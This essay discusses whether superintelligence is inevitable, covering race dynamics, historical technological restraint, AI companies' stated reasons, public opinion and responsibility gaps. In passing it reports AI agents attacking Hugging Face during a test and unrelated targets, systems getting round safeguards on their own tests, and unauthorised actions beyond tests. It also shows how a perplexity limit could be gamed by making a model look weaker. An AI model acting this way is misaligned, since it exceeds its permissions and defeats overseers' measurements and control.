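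Belief in an unavoidable race could work like the rumour about the bank. Imagine two laboratories that can either race to build superintelligence or wait. These are the benefits to the first laboratory, on an invented scale:

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories would do best if both waited, but neither wants to wait alone. If q is the chance that the other races, waiting is worth 4(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q, so racing is better whenever q is above one third. Both would therefore wait if they trusted each other to, but if each becomes convinced that the other will race, both will race, and both will think they were right about the other.

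If the 3 is changed to a 5, a laboratory gains most by racing alone. Racing is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so trust will not help. The laboratories would need an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it. Dafoe and Mechanize's founders describe a situation like this. Which table is closer to the truth depends largely on how dangerous the machine is. A laboratory gains by being first only if it can control what it builds. If it can't, winning could be as bad for its own staff as for everyone else.

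Fisher and Severini think that strong belief in transformation creates pressure to be first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is mistaken. A chief executive who says publicly that nobody can stop superintelligence is therefore giving her rivals a reason to hurry as well as making a forecast, and people can ask her whether she meant to.

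### What people have given up so far

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that contemporaries had thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 possible cases and says many need much more investigation. Some look doubtful. For example, he suggests that American drivers in the early twentieth century came to prefer petrol cars to electric ones because petrol seemed more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range.

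He gives a good reason why people underestimate restraint. They remember the weapons that countries built and mostly forget the ones that countries decided against. When historians come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. One weapon that nobody built was a ten-gigaton bomb planned by Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

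People have prevented a technology if nobody has built it, delayed it if somebody built it later than was possible, and reshaped it if they changed its form, spread or use. Prevention is always provisional, because somebody could still build the technology later.

| Technology | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Birth of a cloned human | Many countries banned it and scientists condemned it | Prevented so far |
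| Radioactive "death dust" weapons | The US, UK and Soviet Union abandoned their programmes | Prevented so far as a standard weapon |
| Firearms in Japan | The shoguns restricted them until foreign navies arrived | Delayed |
| Thinking machines for the US military | A research programme lost its funding in the early 1990s, and others later revived the goal | Delayed |
| Weather warfare | The US seeded clouds over Vietnam, and a treaty later banned the practice | Reshaped |
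| Biological weapons | A treaty banned them, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it | Reshaped |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, and most other programmes ended | Reshaped |

Barnett and his colleagues find human cloning the most awkward case. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 276 failures. An American team cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team produced cloned monkeys a few years later. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby has been born. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, and the United States has no federal law against it. Much of the restraint has come from scientists themselves and from the obvious danger to the child.

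Mechanize's founders reply that cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, because a cloned genius has to grow up like anyone else. They add that one generation is too short a time to tell. The first point is a good one, because restraint is easier when nobody loses much by it. Disapproval alone also doesn't stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In making the second point, the founders concede that a technology can be held back for a generation, but they seem not to notice how much that would matter. If people held superintelligence back that long, many of those who are now middle-aged or older could live out their lives without it, and researchers would have about thirty more years to learn how to control it.

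Biological weapons show that a ban can have some effect even when some governments break it. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide its weapons programme. But a government that wants biological weapons now has to conceal them from its own allies and scientists, and it cannot display them or openly threaten anyone with them. Most governments seem to have concluded that these weapons are not worth having.

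Even the bomb, which Mechanize's founders chose as their test, is mixed evidence. They are right that nobody prevented it, but according to Verfassungsblog, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Some of the states that abandoned their programmes had a partial substitute in an American promise to defend them, which had to be negotiated.

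Money alone does not always overcome restraint either. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the value of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to cool the earth) at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The group's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* credits scientists and activists with preventing even research on it. That claim is now too strong, because a British government agency agreed in 2025 to pay for small outdoor experiments. Geoengineering is also an easy technology to refuse by Dafoe's theory, because a cooler planet would benefit every country, so no country falls behind its rivals by holding back.

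*What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each case, somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead but held back or proceeded cautiously. None of these technologies would have let one country dominate the others, so the cases give some reason to think people will give up money and convenience, but much less reason to think they will give up power.

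The record therefore supports a modest version of Mechanize's claim. People have often refused technologies whose advantages were small, slow or widely shared. When the advantage was large and quick, they have mostly delayed or reshaped the technology rather than refused it. Maas thinks AI will be harder to restrain than most of his cases. Those technologies often took a long and uncertain time to develop with nothing to sell along the way, or were controlled by a single institution, or were hated by the public. AI companies have many competitors and profitable products at every stage. But a superintelligence might escape from the country that built it and kill its own inventors, as a contagious germ weapon might. That may give governments a selfish reason for restraint that they lacked with the printing press or the machine loom.

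AI Impacts observes that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread once the designs and skills exist. Britain, for example, failed to keep its machinery at home. A society that wants to refuse superintelligence would do better to try before anyone has built it.

### Whether to hasten or to wait

Barnett and his colleagues say that people's only real choice is whether to speed the revolution up themselves or leave it for somebody else to start, and their essay recommends one of these options. They grant that barriers and regulations can cause delay. So by the formal test for fatalism, neither the date of full automation nor anything that depends on it is fated, even on their own account.

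Their reasons for hurrying are that full automation would bring enormous wealth, medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These are serious reasons, and they would justify hurrying even if automation were avoidable. If they are mistaken, inevitability alone does not justify hurrying.

How much a delay matters can be estimated roughly. About 60 million people die each year. If the new medicine would save half of them, each year of waiting costs 30 million lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than

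30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

Nobody knows whether an extra year of safety research would achieve that. Barnett has argued elsewhere that a pause would do little to reduce the danger and that the lives AI could save make the risk worth accepting. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 20%, and that careful work could halve it within a decade, would expect each year of that work to reduce it by about one percentage point and would want to wait. Both give reasons that other people can examine, and neither has to appeal to inevitability.

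They would also want to examine Barnett's own earlier work. In an article from the same year, which Drago quotes, he guessed that there was about a one in three chance that within 20 years AI would push wages below the level needed to stay alive, and a two in three chance that it would within 100. Mechanize answers that people will live on investments, welfare and charity, because rich countries already redistribute a great deal and the new economy will be far richer. Drago replies that governments now depend on their citizens' work and taxes. In many oil states, where governments depend on these much less, rulers have kept the money and neglected the public. Mechanize's founders prefer the example of Qatar, whose citizens live very well. It would be reasonable to ask them, before they speed anything up, why they expect most countries to turn out like Qatar.

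People who want to slow AI down have the same duty to give reasons, because if the machines would have been safe, a great many patients would die during a ten-year delay who could have been saved. The engineer's signature will not determine whether automation ever happens, but it may change the date by a few hours. If Drago is right that AI companies are desperately short of talent (he says Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars), the most skilled people in the field could change the date by much more.

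## Companies, governments and the public: who has given reasons, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can do more to change when superhuman intelligence arrives than the people who run AI companies, and since 2023 they have published long explanations of what they are doing. Scientists, campaigners and heads of government have published their own reasons for wanting the companies to slow down. A reader could get through the main documents in an afternoon and see which claims come with evidence.

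### From the pause letter to the United Nations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not do this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". More than 30,000 people signed.

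No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but didn't think a pause was realistic.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but the signatories wanted time for laboratories to agree on shared safety rules, outside experts to audit them, and governments to set up proper regulators. Amodei now asks for outside evaluators and new laws himself, and people could have started on both in 2023.

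Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Signing committed them to nothing, but if their machines kill people, they can hardly claim that the general danger never occurred to them.

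The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further than the statement. Its researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, though they think an aggressive enough policy could prevent it.

The Future of Life Institute organised another statement in October 2025, whose signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which nobody should lift before there is

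1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
2. "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions have to hold, and even then the signatories do not promise to support lifting the ban. Unlike Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity, this ban sets conditions a company can try to meet. But it doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or whose public has to agree. If nine in ten researchers were satisfied, and most people approved in every large country except India, the signatories could reasonably disagree about whether their conditions had been met.

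On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than twenty countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), citing AI systems that had recently got round the safeguards on their own tests. They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission.

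The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the Security Council with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents had attacked during a test that summer. All three called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Amodei told the UN that AI, if people managed it poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

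Within a week, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) more bluntly summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

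Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted much more. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous research, and close its market to companies that ignored basic safety.

### Why the companies say they build it

Altman gave one reason in an email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In a 2023 essay for OpenAI, he wrote that AI's benefits were so great that he did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".

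Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

These are reasons why stopping might be undesirable, but none of them shows that it is infeasible. The first is a good argument against the democracies stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that China also keeps, and Amodei himself wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety. Trump's speech at the UN is better evidence that a joint stop is infeasible for now, but it reflects one government's decision, which that government or its successor could reverse.

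Amodei does not think the outcome is fixed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but says the belief that doom is inevitable is "false and self-fulfilling". Like Vinge, he can consistently hold that the machines will arrive and that people will decide how well it goes. But a belief in the machines' arrival can also be self-fulfilling, as when two laboratories race because each expects the other to. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that Altman and Musk present politics as prediction when they warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that might cause it.

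Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, "not inevitable".

### The case for beating careless rivals

Suppose a careful company would cause a catastrophe with probability c if it built superintelligence first, and its careless rival with probability r. If the careful company joins the race, it has a chance w of winning, but the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which adds s to the danger whoever wins. Joining makes the world safer only if

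s < w(r − c).

In an invented example, the risk of disaster is 5% if a careful company wins the race and 15% if its rival does. If the careful company joins with an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 15% to 10%, so joining helps only if the added hurry raises the risk by less than 5 percentage points. A company that justifies joining this way therefore needs evidence that its rivals are more dangerous, that it can beat them, and that it isn't speeding them up much.

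In July 2025 a panel of experts assembled by the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, OpenAI got a C, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. These grades support the claim that some rivals are less careful. But none of the seven, including the leaders, scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman machines under control.

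There is less evidence about hurry. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he does not estimate by how much when he makes the argument. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in November as a year earlier. The finding came from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems and had unusually full access to the company.

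Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also reports the company's explanation that the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI development would be at odds with promoting caution. But it makes competition the company's reason both for building AI and for withholding evidence about it. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table describing what it had left out, which seems to be about as much as an outside evaluator can do under such terms.

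### The case for leading by example

A company at the front might also improve other companies' behaviour, which Amodei calls the Race to the Top. He gives hiring as an example. Recruits often say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

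An engineer weighing several job offers has this kind of influence herself. But the story comes from someone with a stake in it, and "more interest" might mean anything from a new safety team to a line in a job advertisement. Better evidence would be a dated record of which company adopted each practice first, which others copied it, and whether they kept it once it became expensive.

Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. The order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also been asking companies for such policies before its own summit in November 2023, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the others.

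AI companies had imitated one another's safety promises, but they later cited one another as a reason for loosening them. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its original promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors would carry on.

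Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason to want someone other than Amodei to check. It doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, and Karpf partly grants that he means what he says.

### The case from cures

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm delay can do. Clinical trials will show whether his medical prediction is right.

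To justify building superintelligence at the present speed, a company must show that the benefits are large and that patients would lose them if it went more slowly or built something less general. Aguirre argues that controllable tools could cure diseases without any machine that might replace people. To answer him, a company would have to compare what general and specialised systems have achieved on the same medical problems with the same funding.

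Amodei has largely conceded the argument about speed. He now wants companies to slow down, says progress "will still seem fast", and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the earlier rough estimate, two years of delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.75 percentage points, and Amodei presumably has a larger reduction in mind.

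### Promises that outsiders can check

Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely is hard to test, because outsiders can't see what would change the company's mind. It would be easier to hold a company to a limit set in advance. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on a measurement called perplexity, and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

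Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. In its first stage of training, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10.

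Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer published the company's loss curve and wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, it doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay above the agreed perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

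A company could also cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity by making its model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who support such limits but prefer other ways of slowing down, give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. An extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. Suppose one word in 500 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to give each of those words a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. This adds about 50/500, or 0.1, to the model's average loss, but the model can still do almost everything it could do before.

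So someone has to inspect the models as well as the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. If the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings, those findings would do more to answer the public's questions than another essay would.

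### Reasons without consent

A company may explain its decisions well and still lack the consent of the people they affect. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry quoted in the Daily Maverick, says that six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Even Altman, in a remark that Torres repeats, has said that if he weren't involved he would be asking, in coarser language, why these people get to decide what happens to him.

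The journalist Garrison Lovely develops the objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), arguing that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking people whether to build the machine, whereas companies ask only how they would adjust it. Anthropic once helped to convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the principles it trains its model on, but the company decided whether to use their answers. Lovely asks whether any public would vote for a technology meant to replace its own labour, or for letting machines design their successors. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to giving governments a say in their use.

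Amodei responded to this sort of criticism in November by saying that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". He has also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and limits on speed. When CBS asked whether he would hand the technology over, he suggested some form of joint governance by elected governments, because he worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could.

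The companies' best reply to the objection that the public never consented is that nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet either. If every person had to agree to every risk, one objector could forbid anything, including a vaccine. Democracies instead elect people who can prohibit dangerous activities, and those people are free to prohibit the development of superhuman intelligence. A delay would also affect people who haven't consented to it, including patients who would die in the meantime.

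This is a good answer to anyone who demands each person's consent, but a weaker one to Lovely, who asks for a collective decision before the machine exists. Electricity did not threaten to kill everyone, and a legislature can't prohibit a machine that has already escaped its control. Amodei told CBS that joint governance would be "the work of years", but he has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" might arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the machine will arrive before joint governance can authorize it. American voters also could not consent on behalf of Indonesians, who would face the same danger.

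A company has a duty to give reasons for what it does whether or not people consent to it. An honest explanation shows people what they are being asked to consent to, but it does not replace their consent, which would change what the company may do. A company can therefore meet its duty to explain and still be acting without permission.

### Who "we" are

The title *We Must Pace the Frontier* leaves unclear who must do the pacing. When Amodei writes that "we would stop", he means Anthropic. When he writes that "we must not allow" authoritarian states to build AI first, he seems to mean the democracies. Governments use "we" just as freely. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories reaffirm a "common responsibility" for building AI that is safe and widely available. People can hold a company or a ministry to such a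 statement only if they know which part of the responsibility belongs to it.

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. He disliked blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. He also disliked blaming the whole organisation, because that lets each member avoid individual responsibility. He wanted to ask what each official contributed and what she knew at the time.

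Small individual failings can add up to a large one. Suppose five people check a new model for a dangerous flaw, and each has an even chance of noticing it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each relaxes a little because four others are checking, and the chance of noticing falls to one in four, the chance that all five miss it rises to 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Each person's lapse is small, but the group is nearly eight times as likely to miss the flaw. Thompson later argued that organisations should make particular people answerable for designing and overseeing such procedures. In this example, the manager who let five people share one job without dividing it would have more to answer for than any of the checkers.

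Sometimes the organisation itself has to answer. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. It is fit to be held responsible if it also meets three conditions:

1. It faces a choice between options that are better or worse, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge them.
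3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

Asking the members one at a time may not be enough. Suppose three directors agree to release a model only if it passed its safety tests and the safeguards against misuse will work.

| | Did it pass its tests? | Will the safeguards work? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | No |
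| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two factual questions and draws the conclusion that follows, it releases a model that two of its three directors thought it should withhold. Ben and Carla can each truthfully say they were against it, and Ann can say she was only one vote. But the board still released the model, and someone has to be able to explain why on its behalf. List and Pettit think each director is still answerable for their own vote and for accepting a procedure that could produce such a result.

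An AI company with a board, a safety staff and control over its own computers easily meets all three conditions. A state meets them too, though less clearly, because its president, legislature and courts may disagree. Within two weeks in September 2026, the United States refused international governance of AI and signed a safety accord with the companies. These decisions are compatible, but the public can fairly ask the government what it expects a voluntary national accord to do about a machine built abroad.

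Humanity fails the test because, although it faces the choice, it has no procedure for forming a judgement and nobody who could act on one. Sutton gives a similar reason for thinking succession is inevitable. The lack of a procedure or anyone to act also means that nobody can excuse a decision by attributing it to humanity, which hasn't decided anything. When someone says "we are building our successors", the people to question are those building them.

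A crowd that can't act together may still be at fault for not organising itself. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers on an underground train could be responsible for failing to organise to stop an assault, if it was obvious that they should. The leaders who asked for an international institution have at least tried to organise. Governments that refuse owe the others an explanation of how they would prevent the danger without such an institution.

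### What the public wants

In April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults about the open letter and asked whether they would support a six-month pause. About 69% said yes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a differently worded question in the same month and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The samples are too large for chance to explain much of the gap, so most of it probably comes from the wording.

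The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proved safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as fast as possible. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, and the 64% includes both people who might accept superhuman AI one day and people who never would. Still, the result gives Lovely some support, because it suggests that a company asking permission to develop it as fast as possible would lose the vote badly, though respondents weren't told what they might lose from a delay.

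In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and about six in ten thought they had little or no control. Someone who feels this lack of control might still believe that a government could stop superintelligence.

Official documents may encourage the stronger belief that AI is inevitable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. They detect a similar determinism among people who fear AI, people who celebrate it and people who criticise its present harms. However, they analysed only one text for each group. The text representing people who fear AI came from MIRI, whose researchers say outright that governments can avert the catastrophe they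 fear.

Experiments on other subjects suggest how such language might affect people. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay and colleagues gave 288 people different forecasts of the result. Supporters of either party found the candidate they opposed more acceptable when they read that he was likely to win. In a study by Kristin Laurin and colleagues (2012), people who believed a lower speed limit was definitely coming viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who believed it might still fail viewed it less favourably. People seem to resist a restriction while they think they can, then accept it once they think it is certain.

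People may not accept superintelligence as readily as a speed limit, since it is a much bigger change and could kill them. But if the effect carries over, a company that convinces the public its machine can't be stopped will make people more willing to accept it. That acceptance would be poor evidence of the "strong public buy-in" that the October 2025 statement requires, because people would believe they had no choice.

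Calling an act unavoidable may do less to reduce blame when the person wanted to do it. Robert Woolfolk and colleagues (2006) asked people to judge a man whom hijackers force to shoot his friend, who has been having an affair with the man's wife. Readers held the man more responsible when he wanted to kill the friend than when the order horrified him, even when the hijackers had left him no choice. An executive who has said for years that she looks forward to superintelligence may therefore not persuade the public by claiming that nobody could have stopped it.

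## Who answers once decisions pass to machines

Executives who can't excuse a decision as inevitable may soon be able to say that a machine made it. Companies and governments already let AI systems do work that people used to do, and a superintelligence would be better than its owners at most of the decisions they could give it. Delegation here means handing a decision to a machine while keeping, or appearing to keep, authority over it. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is then responsible for the result.

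### The lifts that learned

The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In one of his examples, an office tower's lifts, which learn from the building's traffic, leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money.

People usually know whom to blame for a machine. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The instructions, written or simply understood, tell the user what the thing will do and so give him control of it. Lifts that go on learning don't keep to any such instructions. Matthias reasons roughly as follows:

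1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its owner can predict everything it will do.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of what it does.
4. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Matthias doubted that human supervisors could close this gap. In another of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines.

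The third step is the weak one. The lifts learn by trial and error, so their maker knows that they will sometimes strand people, though not whom or when. Some philosophers think responsibility requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm, and by that standard the maker foresaw enough. Matthias grants in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI would have even less excuse.

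### Arrangements that people make

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that Matthias treats two decisions as one. A society could use a machine that nobody can understand or control and still hold someone responsible for what it does. Strict liability already makes companies pay for some harms they could not control, and licensed engineers are legally liable for the drawings they sign off. Johnson borrows the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship in which someone owes an explanation to a forum, such as the public, which can question and judge them and perhaps impose consequences. People set up these relationships, so a machine's complexity can't end them. Johnson also worries that talk of an inevitable responsibility gap gets people used to the idea and distracts them from designing machines that someone can control.

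Johnson is right about explanations and compensation. A law could make the lift company compensate the executive, much as a customer pays for a vase he could hardly have avoided breaking, and could make it explain why it sold lifts that learn. But the company did not control what the lifts did that day, and no law could change that. If blame requires control, some harms may still leave nobody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, connects this debate with older disputes about resentment and the other reactive attitudes. A victim who has received compensation and an explanation may well still want someone to resent.

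Matthias himself later emphasised human arrangements. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

This gap now exists in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their systems took unauthorised actions outside their tests, some of them illegal. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, observes that nobody has attributed these actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests. On Johnson's view, governments have failed to arrange for someone to be responsible, but they still could.

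### Would a gap ever be welcome?

Danaher (2022) would leave some responsibility gaps open. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he considers a doctor who has two dying patients and can save only one. Whatever she does, she fails one of them, and she may feel guilty for years. If she passed the choice to a colleague, the colleague would suffer instead, but a machine could choose without suffering. Danaher thinks this relief is worth having, but he also thinks the doctor will get it only if people don't blame her for the machine's choice. He would delegate only tragic choices of this kind, and only to a reliable machine.

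The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can shed responsibility in this way. Suppose hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments. They would be responsible if they divided it themselves, and he doesn't see why choosing a machine should change that. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for choosing an arbitrator even when the arbitrator's ruling is open to criticism. He adds that nobody should blame the managers for a tragic choice even if they make it themselves.

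That last point seems right, but it weakens his case for the machine. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame, people can stop blaming her without buying a machine. A machine would still spare her the choice, which is a real benefit. But the hospital would still have to explain to the dead patient's family why it used the machine and what it told the machine to count.

Danaher suggests that designers might sometimes hide how a machine weighs considerations against each other. When two patients have equal claims, a lottery would serve the same purpose more honestly, because everyone can check that it was fair. He prefers machines to lotteries when there are many considerations of unequal weight, but that is when a patient's family has most reason to ask how the machine weighed them.

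He accepts that companies might call ordinary decisions tragic to escape blame. Alan Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when someone uses a machine to obscure their own part in a harm. Their example is Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its advertising algorithm after the algorithm helped place anti-Semitic advertisements. An AI company could similarly describe releasing a superintelligence as a tragic choice between the patients it might cure and the people it might kill. But unlike the doctor, who has to choose tonight, the company can usually postpone its decision.

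### Responsible machines and irresponsible people

Charles Rubin worried about people who would delegate nearly everything to machines, unlike a doctor who delegates one terrible choice and keeps the rest of her job. His 2011 essay for The New Atlantis criticized both Domin in *R.U.R.* and researchers who hoped to build "Friendly AI" (machines that people could safely trust with great power) for taking on responsibility so that everyone else could have less of it. Each task that a machine takes over makes the next one easier to hand over, until people find it hard to say what their own purpose is.

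Rubin also doubted that people could supervise a machine with better moral judgement than theirs. His reasoning comes to this:

1. A machine with only average human judgement would be no safer to trust with enormous power than an average human.
2. A machine with much better judgement would sometimes do right things that looked wrong to people.
3. Its mistakes would look wrong to people too.
4. So when one of its decisions looked wrong, people could not tell whether the machine had made a mistake or they had failed to understand it.

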